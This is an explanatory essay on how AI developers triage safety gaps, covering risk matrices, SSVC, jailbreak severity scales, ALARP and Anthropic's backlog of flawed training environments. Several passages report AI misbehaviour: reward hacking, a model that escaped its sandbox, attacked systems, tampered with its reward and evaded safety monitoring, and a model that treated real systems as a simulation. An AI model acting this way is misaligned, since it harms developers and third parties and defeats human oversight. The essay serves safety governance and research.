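# How AI developers and regulators decide which safety gaps to accept, fix or fund

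## What a safety shortfall is and what can be done about it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large AI models that write, program and carry out computer tasks with little supervision. The most capable, called frontier models, could also help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network, so developers add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual ones, which are removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its inputs and outputs for misuse, and limiting who can use it and what it can access. All of these have limits. Removing all the biology that might help an attacker would also make the model useless for vaccine research, and later training can quickly make a model stop refusing harmful requests. Developers therefore combine several safeguards,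 but they still find gaps.

A safety shortfall, or gap, is a known difference between the protection an AI system has and the protection it needs or its developer promised. The difference must be known because nobody can decide what to do about a flaw they haven't found. People often disagree about how much protection a system needs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside scorecard of AI companies, advises OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of using a model internally before broad internal use begins. OpenAI could accept the description of its practice and still deny that it amounts to a gap. It is easier to check whether a developer has kept a promise, although the developer can later change the promise.

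### Some technical terms

Some safety shortfalls start in training. Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and adjusting it towards whatever scored well. In reward hacking, the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, for instance by altering the test that grades its code.

Users and third parties can also cause safety failures. A jailbreak is a request that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in a web page, email or file, and a model that reads it during a task follows it as if it came from the user.

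Among the defenses, a classifier is a program that labels text (as weapons-related, for example) so the system can block it. A monitor is a program or person that watches what a model does and raises an alarm or stops the work when something looks wrong. A sandbox is a computing environment where a model can run code without reaching anything outside it.

### Four kinds of shortfall

A harmful behaviour is a fault in what the model itself does. For example, someone might ask a coding agent, a model that does programming tasks on its own, to tidy up a database, and the agent might delete customer records to make an error message go away.

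A weak safeguard is one that exists but works less well than its owner assumed. For example, a classifier might catch nearly every question about nerve agents in English but miss a third of them in Swahili. Risk managers in other industries know this problem well. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international guideline better known as ISO 31000, states that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

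A missing check is a filter that nobody switched on or a test that nobody ran. Even a good filter has no effect on conversations it isn't applied to. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a real case.

A broken promise is a gap between a developer's published policy and its conduct. If a developer commits in its policy to having outside experts test every new model before release, and then releases one without that test, it has broken its promise even if the model turns out to be harmless.

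It can be hard to establish that a developer has broken a safety promise, because developers revise their policies. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models, took effect on February 24, 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, the new version dropped the company's commitment to pause and introduced a list of non-binding safety goals, though it did not lower any existing safeguard. Anthropic can no longer break the pause commitment, because it has withdrawn it. Changing a threshold can also remove a shortfall without any change to the system. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.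 Anthropic's position is that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

### Where findings come from

Developers routinely find safety shortfalls through evaluations, the tests they run on a model before and after release. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to defeat the safeguards. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Incidents reveal gaps through actual harm or a near miss. In an audit, someone independent of the team examines the system, its records or the company's claims about it. Employees and contractors also report problems they notice in their daily work.

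The failures a test finds depend on how the developer designs it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing each safeguard alone helps to identify the weak component, while testing them together can expose failures in how they interact, even when each works correctly alone. A developer that only tests safeguards separately will miss these interaction failures.

Safety gaps may also soon become much faster to find. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) compares an automated red-teaming system with the human participants in the company's bug bounties. Both tried to get past three generations of Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers on the same 8 questions, for a total of 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Anthropic designed and judged the comparison, which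 covers only one narrow kind of safeguard. But if the result carries over to other safeguards, developers will learn of gaps far faster than they can rebuild systems, and will have to spend more of their effort deciding which gaps to work on.

METR (2026), an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on AI systems automating research and development. It published two versions of its review, one covering the report as METR first received it and one anticipating changes to the public text. Developers may also share findings with each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities, but notes that the details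 of its implementation and use are unclear.

### Accept, patch or rebuild

Suppose a team discovers that the sandbox where it tests coding agents lets them reach more of the internet than the tests require. Whoever is in charge has three options.

- Accept the risk. The tests end next week and the agents are not very capable, so the manager leaves the connection as it is.
- Make a procedural fix, meaning a change of rule, configuration, review step or single patch that leaves the underlying design alone. Here an engineer blocks the unneeded addresses.
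- Fund an engineering programme, which means work over weeks or months that rebuilds systems and takes people or computing power from other projects. Here the team builds a new test environment with no route to the internet and moves every test into it.

Any of the three may come with an interim measure, which is a temporary restriction or pause that limits harm during a repair or while someone decides whether to make one. In the example, the manager stops all test runs until the block is in place. Developers have written the largest interim measures into their policies in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies set conditions for halting development and deployment when safeguards cannot manage the risks.

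The outcomes can also follow one another. The same manager might pause the tests today, block the addresses tomorrow, start the rebuild next month and accept the remaining risk in the meantime.

Acceptance is the outcome most open to abuse, since from outside it can look the same as doing nothing. ISO's vocabulary standard, ISO 31073, defines risk acceptance narrowly as an "informed decision to take a particular risk", and says accepted risks stay under monitoring and review. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reprints the standard unchanged. ProtectUK, a British police website on security, also warns that retaining a risk does not mean ignoring it, and says acceptance may be temporary. Practice is looser than ISO's definition. A manager who knows about a gap and leaves the ticket open for a year has not accepted the risk in ISO's sense, but the people exposed to it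 are in the same position as if the manager had signed a form. It makes sense to count both cases as accepted risk, and to check whether anyone wrote down a reason for each.

Anthropic has published one decision that comes close to the careful version, with a stated reason and a retest. It had been running an extra check of whether samples of its training data agreed with the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. In October 2026 Anthropic said that it no longer runs this check routinely, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching. A recent re-run again flagged nothing. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the check found nothing because there was nothing to find or because it was not sensitive enough.

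### The same choices in ISO and NIST terms

Older industries have a standard list of responses to risk. In ISO 31000, the step after judging a risk is "risk treatment", and ISO's vocabulary standard lists seven options for it. The American counterpart for AI is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. The two lists correspond roughly to the three outcomes as follows.

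| ISO treatment option | NIST response | Outcome for a shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity | Avoiding | Interim measure if temporary; otherwise the developer drops the model or feature |
| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Accepting | Accept |
| Remove the source of the risk | Mitigating | Usually an engineering programme |
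| Change the likelihood | Mitigating | Procedural fix or engineering programme |
| Change the consequences | Mitigating | Procedural fix or engineering programme |
| Share the risk, for example by contract or insurance | Transferring | No repair; the remaining risk still needs a decision |
| Retain the risk by informed decision | Accepting | Accept |

Dropping a product for good is a fourth option, besides accepting, fixing or funding a safety gap, but it is expensive for a company that makes its money selling models. Sharing or transferring a risk changes who pays but does little for the people harmed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) excludes both transfer and acceptance from its definition of risk mitigation because neither reduces harm in itself.

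Neither list distinguishes a patch from a rebuild. A one-line configuration change and a six-month rebuild both count as mitigation, although they differ enormously in cost and in how many future failures they prevent. Choosing between a patch and a rebuild is often harder for an AI developer than choosing among the listed options, because a rebuild needs the same people and computers as the next model.

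NIST does provide for interim measures. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use, and for responsibilities to be assigned in advance. NIST is updating the framework, and a third edition of ISO's *Risk management*, now a committee draft, will replace the 2018 guideline.

### Inherent, residual and marginal risk

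How much risk a developer accepts depends on which kind of risk it counts. Inherent risk is what a system would pose without safeguards. Residual risk is what remains once safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is what the system adds to the risk that would exist without it, for instance from rival systems that offer the same help.

Suppose a model without safeguards would have a 2% chance per year of contributing to some serious harm, and its safeguards reduce that chance by 90%. The residual risk is 2% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2% per year, or about one year in 500. Suppose also that without this model, the same people would have used rival systems, with a 0.15% chance per year of the same harm. The marginal risk is then 0.2% − 0.15% = 0.05 percentage points per year.

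All three figures describe the same model on the same day, so a reader has to know which one a developer is quoting. They can also change by different amounts. If a retest shows that the safeguards stop only 80% of the harm, the residual risk doubles to 0.4%, while the marginal risk rises fivefold to 0.25 points. If instead the rivals improve their safeguards until they would cause only 0.05%, the first model's marginal risk triples to 0.15 points, even though that model has not changed.

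Real estimates are seldom this neat. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers judge whether residual risk is acceptable before they continue with training or deployment, but that some developers and outside researchers have only begun to explore structured methods for estimating that risk from safeguard tests. Some developers are also trying out safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Definitions of residual risk also differ. NIST treats it as the sum of all unmitigated risks, which suggests that one could add it up from a list, but ISO warns that it can include risks nobody has identified.

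### Looking for a public register

A register with one line per gap, giving the outcome chosen and the reason, would be the natural way to record these decisions. Official guidance describes something close to this. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies its framework, suggests that organisations document their residual risks and mark which they have accepted, transferred or only minimally mitigated. *The Orange Book*, the UK Government's guide to risk management for public bodies, says these bodies should record why they chose an option, who approves it and who carries it out, what resources it needs and when the work should finish.

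A brief search in October 2026 found no AI developer that publishes such a register for its open gaps, though the search may have missed one.

The closest example was Anthropic's roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates and a dated log of changes. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) archives old goals with a status such as "completed" or "retired". The roadmap lists goals rather than gaps, and readers have to infer from scattered remarks which gaps the company chose to fix first and which to leave. In May 2026 it moved one target date for its long-range security research from May 15 to September 30, so that the people involved could speed up a broad hardening of its internal systems. That hardening aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of key improvements by July 1, 2027, so Anthropic expects that some may still be unfinished then. In October it reported testing its arguments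 about model alignment (whether the models behave as intended) less extensively than it had planned. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these decisions. Full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the whole text, but the public version has redactions, partly to keep information about current protections from attackers. That reason is fair, because a complete public list of unfixed gaps would help attackers.

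Evidence of how developers sort safety gaps must therefore come from their frameworks, risk reports and incident accounts. Frameworks contain the rules a company set itself, but few of the decisions it made under them. Risk reports come closer to showing those decisions. Anthropic describes its first, from February 2026, as an evaluation of catastrophic risk that considers both what its systems can do and the measures in place. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) judged that the company's 186-page August 2026 report revealed a good deal that it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. His praise was conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst. Incident accounts give the most detail about repairs, but they cover only gaps that have already caused trouble. A gap that a developer quietly accepted, and that never led to an incident, may appear in none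 of the three.

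## How findings are recorded, rated and ranked

Before a developer can accept, patch or rebuild anything, someone has to record what they observed in a form that other people can act on. Suppose an outside researcher notices that a company's coding agent sends a user's passwords to a stranger after reading a certain kind of web page. She fills in the company's reporting form, and the staff who receive it then have several jobs.

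- Reproduction: an engineer tries to make the same thing happen again.
- Scope check: someone decides whether the flaw lies in the company's own system and whether its reporting rules cover it.
- Severity: a reviewer rates how bad the harm would be.
- Likelihood: the reviewer rates how probable the harm is.
- Owner: a manager names the person who has to deal with it.
- Deadline: the owner gets a date.

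The order of confirming and prioritising reports varies. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?*, a guide from a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, gives three possible decisions on an incoming report: decline it, track it without overt action, or coordinate a response. Reproducing the vulnerability is part of coordinating a response, so a report may get a rough priority before anyone has confirmed it.

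Engineers may be unable to reproduce a flaw because the report leaves out details they need. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. To repair a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it, and where the user was, since local laws differ. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Claude, for example, comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products, so a report that names only "Claude" gives an engineer little information.

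A longer form would help engineers but discourage people from reporting flaws. The forms ranged from 7 fields, for OpenAI's programme on the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Longpre and colleagues built a form that starts with a few classification questions and then shows only the fields that apply, of which 6 are compulsory. People can also use it to send one report to several developers and registries at once. Recipients do not share reports by default, so two companies can receive reports of the same flaw and rank it differently without knowing.

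Staff also have to decide how to count flaws. Research described in AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which broadly bypass a model's safeguards, in two of four frontier models. All of them combined simple, public techniques. A developer could log such findings as 200 medium problems or as one severe problem with a common cause, and that choice alone could greatly change their ranking.

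### Severity by likelihood

The simplest way to rank findings is a risk matrix. Safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm, as Ziosi and colleagues note. The reviewer picks the matrix row for a finding's likelihood and the column for its severity, and the cell where they meet gives its priority. Here is an invented example.

| Chance of harm per year | Minor: under 10 people harmed | Serious: 10 to 1,000 | Catastrophic: over 1,000 |
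| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely: over 50% | Medium | High | High |
| Possible: 10% to 50% | Low | High | High |
| Unlikely: under 10% | Low | Medium | High |

The matrix is easy to learn, and a manager can quickly see why one gap outranks another. But each cell covers a wide range of probabilities and harms, so the matrix can rank gaps in the wrong order. If gap A has a 9% chance per year of harming 900 people, it is rated unlikely and serious, which makes it Medium priority. If gap B has an 11% chance per year of harming 12 people, it is rated possible and serious, which makes it High priority. Yet the expected harm from gap A is 0.09 × 900 = 81 people per year, about 60 times the 0.11 × 12 = 1.3 expected from gap B.

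Narrower bands would reduce this error only if reviewers could tell a 9% chance from an 11% chance. An insurer can look up how often a model of car is stolen, but nobody has comparable records for a safeguard that a developer launched last month. The chance of an attack may also jump on the day someone posts the technique online. I expect most likelihood ratings for new AI flaws to be educated guesses, so reviewers should write down their reasons to help colleagues revise the ratings later.

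### The risk priority number

Failure mode and effects analysis is an engineering method in which a team lists every way a system could fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity measures how bad the effect would be, occurrence measures how often the failure is likely to happen, and detectability measures how hard it would be to catch in time, with 10 for a failure that nobody would notice. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000 and starts with the failures that have the highest numbers.

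Adding detectability is useful for AI developers because a gap that triggers an alarm within seconds is much less worrying than one that stays hidden for months. The problem is multiplying the ratings together, as these invented scores show.

| Shortfall | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Risk priority number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A biological-weapons filter fails in rare cases | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
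| A coding agent deletes files that its user wanted | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |

The team would fix the deleted files first, although the other failure is catastrophic. The scores only indicate order, but multiplying them treats them as amounts. A severity of 10 then counts as two and a half times as bad as a 4, even if the 10 stands for thousands of deaths and the 4 for a lost afternoon of work. Similarly, a rare catastrophe scoring 10 × 2 × 3 ties with a constant nuisance scoring 2 × 10 × 3, at 60 each.

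A one-point disagreement about a single score can also reverse the order of work. If a second reviewer gives the filter a 4 for detectability, its number rises to 80 and it moves to the top.

A team can limit the damage with a separate rule that sends any failure scoring 9 or 10 for severity to a senior reviewer, regardless of the product of its scores. This works as long as the people scoring severity don't know they can avoid the review by giving an 8.

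### The SSVC decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a method for ranking software vulnerabilities without a score. An analyst answers a few questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022) publishes a version with four outcomes for governments and critical infrastructure.

| Outcome | What the organisation does | When CISA recommends a fix |
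| --- | --- | --- |
| Track | Takes no action now, and reassesses if new information appears | Within standard update timelines |
| Track* | Watches more closely for changes | Within standard update timelines |
| Attend | Involves supervisors, who may seek help or issue a notice | Sooner than standard timelines |
| Act | Involves supervisors and leadership, who agree a response and carry it out | As soon as possible |

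The analyst answers four questions to reach that result. The first is whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and the possible answers are "none", "public proof of concept" (a published demonstration) or "active". The others are whether attackers can reliably automate the attack, whether it gives them partial or total control of the affected software, and how much it would matter to essential services and to people.

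CISA answers the last question with a small matrix that combines how much essential work depends on the software with the effect on public well-being. If the effect would be irreversible, for example because multiple deaths are likely, the answer is "high" however few organisations use the software. The answer is also "high" if the software directly provides an essential function. A low score elsewhere in the matrix cannot cancel out a likely loss of life, which avoids the worst fault of the risk priority number.

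"Stakeholder-specific" means that the same flaw gets a different priority depending on who is using the software. Suppose the researcher has published a demonstration of the flaw that makes the agent leak passwords, attackers could automate the attack, and the passwords would give them total control. If water companies rely on the agent to run their plants, the outcome is Attend, rising to Act once a credible source reports that criminals are using the flaw. If only hobbyists use the agent and little harm could follow, the outcome starts at Track and rises no further than Attend, even if criminals are using the flaw.

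CISA's full table has 36 combinations of answers, of which 18 lead to Track, 4 to Track*, 10 to Attend and 4 to Act. All four that lead to Act require active exploitation. That requirement makes sense for ordinary software, where defenders have thousands of flaws to patch and criminals use only some of them. But it is a poor rule for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first confirmed use might be catastrophic. An AI developer that copied the decision tree would need a way for flaws to reach Act before anyone is known to have exploited them.

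The tree also has no option for "unknown". CISA tells analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. This requires reliable historical evidence, as CISA concedes, and AI developers have little of it.

CISA has since moved from recommended urgency to fixed dates. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal agencies to repair high-risk vulnerabilities rapidly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out the new table. It has four yes-or-no inputs:

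- whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities
- whether the affected machine is open to the public internet
- whether attackers can automate the attack
- whether the attack gives total control

Depending on the answers, the agency has 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or until the next major upgrade to fix the flaw. In three of the 16 combinations, it must also check within the 3 days whether an attacker has got in. A flaw with no known exploitation can now get a 3-day deadline if the other three answers are all yes, which fixes part of the problem with the older tree. But the new table has no input for public well-being, so it would be an even worse guide than the tree to which AI flaws could kill people.

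### Severity scales for AI flaws

Public AI incident databases don't include a structured score, and *CORTEX* (2025) criticises regulators' frameworks on similar grounds. The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk tiers but doesn't rank particular technical flaws, and NIST's framework has no formal method for quantifying risk. Researchers and companies have tried to fill these gaps, sometimes by borrowing from older security practice.

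*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) applied several existing scoring systems to attacks against language models, including DREAD, which averages scores out of 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. The researchers used language models as raters. For one attack, GPT-4o gave discoverability an 8, while Llama 3 and Perplexity AI gave it a 6. The final ratings of 8, 9, 8, 8 and 6 averaged 7.8, or High. The average would have been 8.2 if the final discoverability rating had been 8. Averaging makes the disagreement about how easy the attack is to find look small without resolving it.

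Another scale relies more on the subject of the attack. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated testing platform from the company Dreadnode, which sorts findings into 15 categories and scores each attack from 0 to 1 for how well it worked. At 0.9 or above, a leaked credential or harmful content is rated Critical, while a general jailbreak or biased output is rated High. Scores from 0.7 up to 0.9 lower these ratings by one level. Below 0.7, findings are rated Medium if they score at least 0.5, Low if they score at least 0.3, and for information only if they score less. A human operator can overrule the automatic rating, and the platform records the change.

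On this scale, an attack that reliably reveals a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) is also Critical. Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and says it does not intend to prevent such leaks. Both positions can be reasonable, because a leak can harm a business that keeps confidential rules in its system prompt but not a company that has already published its prompt. Readers therefore learn very little from a severity label unless they know whose system it applies to.

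0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, from Mozilla's programme for reporting AI flaws, uses a formula instead:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × V + 0.15 × M + 0.3 × R + 0.3 × F)

V is the share of tested vendors that the jailbreak affects, and M is the share of tested models. R is the share of test subjects on which it works, or zero if nobody can adapt it to a new subject. F is the average quality of the harmful output. In 0din's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects, and produces output with an average quality of 80%. Its score is 10 × (0.15 + 0.105 + 0.2 + 0.24) = 6.95.

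This formula is good for comparing the reach of two techniques, but it is a worse guide to what one company should fix first, because it measures how good the output is and has no separate term for how much damage the output could do. For example, a jailbreak that produces perfect instructions for a weapon, but works on only one model out of 31, from one vendor out of 5, and on a single subject, would score 10 × (0.05 + 0.005 + 0 + 0.3), or about 3.5.

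### Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale

A disputed severity rating can have large consequences. According to AI Frontiers, an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. When the model returned, the company argued that companies and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for rating severity.

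Anthropic's early draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
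- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise if, for example, the jailbreak produces one exceptionally dangerous output, is more dangerous in combination with other open findings, or has no near-term fix. In CISA's decision tree, by contrast, the existence of a fix is recorded but doesn't change the priority.

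The floor is the best feature of the draft. It provides a way to raise the rating of a narrow but catastrophic problem that 0din's formula would rank low, and it stops managers from lowering a rating after it has been set. A manager who wants a lower rating will have to dispute the scores on the four axes instead, so it matters who assigns them.

Capability gain measures marginal risk, meaning how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers could already do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been severe, but one that lets a model do the same thing today is rated zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw. This is sensible for ranking jailbreaks against each other, but it also means that a developer's open findings become less severe whenever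 its competitors release something equally dangerous.

A technique's discoverability score can also change quickly. The score is zero if the technique takes months of specialist work to find, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A leak would immediately end that confidentiality. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system already outpaces human bounty hunters, so the months of specialist work may not be much protection against an attacker with similar tools. Reviewers would therefore need to date each score and revisit it.

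### The backlog in Anthropic's training environments

All of these methods require someone with time to apply them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which the company's reviewers ran out of time. The findings in that case were flaws in the company's training environments, which are automatically scored tasks that a model learns from through reinforcement learning.

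Anthropic noticed reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 only late in training, and from then on it built tools to catch unwanted behaviour learned from these environments. The tools began as a few classifiers and became an automated review of every environment before and during training. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after it saw signs of reward hacking, and changed the environments responsible. By spring it was producing environments faster than ever, and faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to rule on each flagged environment, and flaws began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them.

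As a hypothetical example, if the automated review flags 100 environments a week and staff can handle 80, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, 200 flags are waiting, and a new one waits two and a half weeks for a decision. Better ranking would get the worst flags reviewed first, but the backlog would grow just as fast. The developer has to reduce the number of new flags, review them faster, or leave some unread.

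In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month, partly because it had discovered that some training runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The company traced the mistake to several misconfigurations and found other problems in code that had piled up over time.

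During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the underlying software and wrote a specification that every environment must now meet. Environment owners tested and repaired their environments. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could enter another training run.

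Under that last rule, re-certification, a suspect environment stays out of use until someone shows that it works, whereas in an ordinary queue it may stay in use until a reviewer gets to it. The rule gives the team that wants to use the environment a reason to hurry. I think this matters more than the freeze itself, because the queue can grow back once the freeze ends.

### Reviewers who dismiss real flaws

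Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It gives no figure for how often this happened. A wrong dismissal is worse than a delay in one respect, because a delayed flag is still open. It also isn't an accepted risk in ISO's sense, because the reviewer thought there was no flaw and so made no informed decision to accept one.

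A reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may come to expect the next flag to be false too, and a growing queue gives him a reason to close cases quickly. Dismissing a flag might take a minute, while upholding it creates work for a colleague who would rather be building something new. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of this happened, but a developer should assume that it could.

Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. On its own, this would lengthen the queue, because reviewers would spend more time on each case and send more environments back for repair. The company probably also needs to make its flags more precise, so that fewer false alarms reach reviewers, and it expects to work more closely with environment owners to do this.

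A developer can also estimate how often reviewers wrongly dismiss flags by having a second reviewer re-examine a random sample without seeing the first verdict. If reviewers dismissed 2,000 flags last quarter and 10 out of a sample of 200 turn out to be real flaws, the error rate is about 5%, and roughly 100 flawed environments are probably back in use. That would give a manager some basis for deciding whether to spend more on review.

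Another option is to let models do the reviewing. Anthropic did this when it searched for further cases like the July 2026 evaluation incidents. A first pass over roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. But automated reviewers also make mistakes. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the known incidents, the monitor missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as a simulation. If models were used to clear a backlog, people would therefore still need to check a sample of the cases they dismissed.

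### What a wrongly dismissed flag can cost

In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model of the same class as its Claude Opus models on 80 real training environments that it knew were flawed. For each environment, either monitoring had caught a model cheating during a real training run or a quality review had found that cheating was possible.

The resulting model was strongly motivated to get high scores and was willing to do harm to get them. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked the systems of its developer and of third parties. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model before this training and on several of its public models, and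 none misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison of the model before and after training is the most convincing evidence, because it suggests that the flawed environments are the most likely cause.

The retrained model appeared well behaved in tests without a clear grader, so a developer relying on ordinary behavioural tests might have missed the damage. This makes the original flag more valuable than it looks to a busy reviewer.

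The experiment does not measure the harm from wrongly dismissing a single flag. All 80 environments were open to cheating, whereas a wrong dismissal returns one flawed environment to a mostly sound mix. Another language model simulated the results of the model's actions, so nobody knows how closely the model's behaviour would match what it does on real systems. Anthropic also found that training aimed at good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking, so a normal training run has some protection that a count of flawed environments doesn't measure.

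Anthropic concludes that its investment in the spring is a major reason its production models are unlikely to behave like this. The experiment makes this flattering conclusion plausible, but is only indirect evidence for it. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of bad behaviour. In a later assessment, it looked for the cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, its tendency to explain away signs that it was attacking real systems. It found no single root cause, and the reasoning did not become more common during training, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it.

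Research outside Anthropic has found similar but weaker effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a UK AI Security Institute project by Golechha, Black and Bloom, found some broader misbehaviour after reward hacking outside a company's production environments. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models often learn to exploit flaws in their training, and that these habits carry over to other tasks in "structured but limited ways". The models' ordinary performance sometimes held steady or improved as they learned to cheat, so a team that watched only performance scores could mistake a flawed environment for a successful one.

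## When a remaining risk counts as acceptable

A team can use a ranking to decide which gap to work on first, but not when to stop. Every gap on the list may be too dangerous to leave open, or even the top one may be minor enough to accept. Someone has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and there are at least six tests for this.

Suppose a company sells a coding agent to firms that run payment systems. Its engineers estimate a 0.5% chance per year that the agent, with its current safeguards, will cause an outage costing $2 billion. A monitoring system that removes 90% of this risk would cost $30 million a year.

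| Test | The company may accept the risk if | Result in this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed numerical limit | The chance of the harm is below a figure chosen in advance | If the limit is 1 in 1,000 per year, the company must act, because 0.5% is 1 in 200 |
| Capability threshold | The model lacks the abilities it would need to cause the harm | The answer depends on the model's test results, and nobody has to estimate the 0.5% |
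| Cost against benefit | Further safeguards would cost more than the harm they prevent | The company may refuse the monitoring |
| ALARP | Further safeguards would cost grossly more than the harm they prevent | The company may have to buy the monitoring |
| Comparison with rival systems | The agent adds little to the risk that rival systems already create | The company may accept the risk if its customers would otherwise use an equally risky agent |
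| Benefit to the world | The agent does enough good to justify the harm it might do | The company may accept the risk if the agent prevents more outages than it causes |

The same safety gap can therefore pass one test of acceptable risk and fail another. British regulators combine a numerical limit with a requirement to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). AI developers also combine several tests, usually without saying how much weight each gets.

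### ALARP in British law

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". The leading case on what is reasonably practicable is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, from 1949. An unsupported section of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner, and his widow sued. The Board argued that shoring up every roadway in its mines would be too expensive. The Court of Appeal found for the widow.

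Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". Before any accident, the mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. This test favours safety because the owner must take the precaution when the sacrifice and the risk are about equal, and because the owner has to prove its case, so missing evidence counts against the owner rather than the miner.

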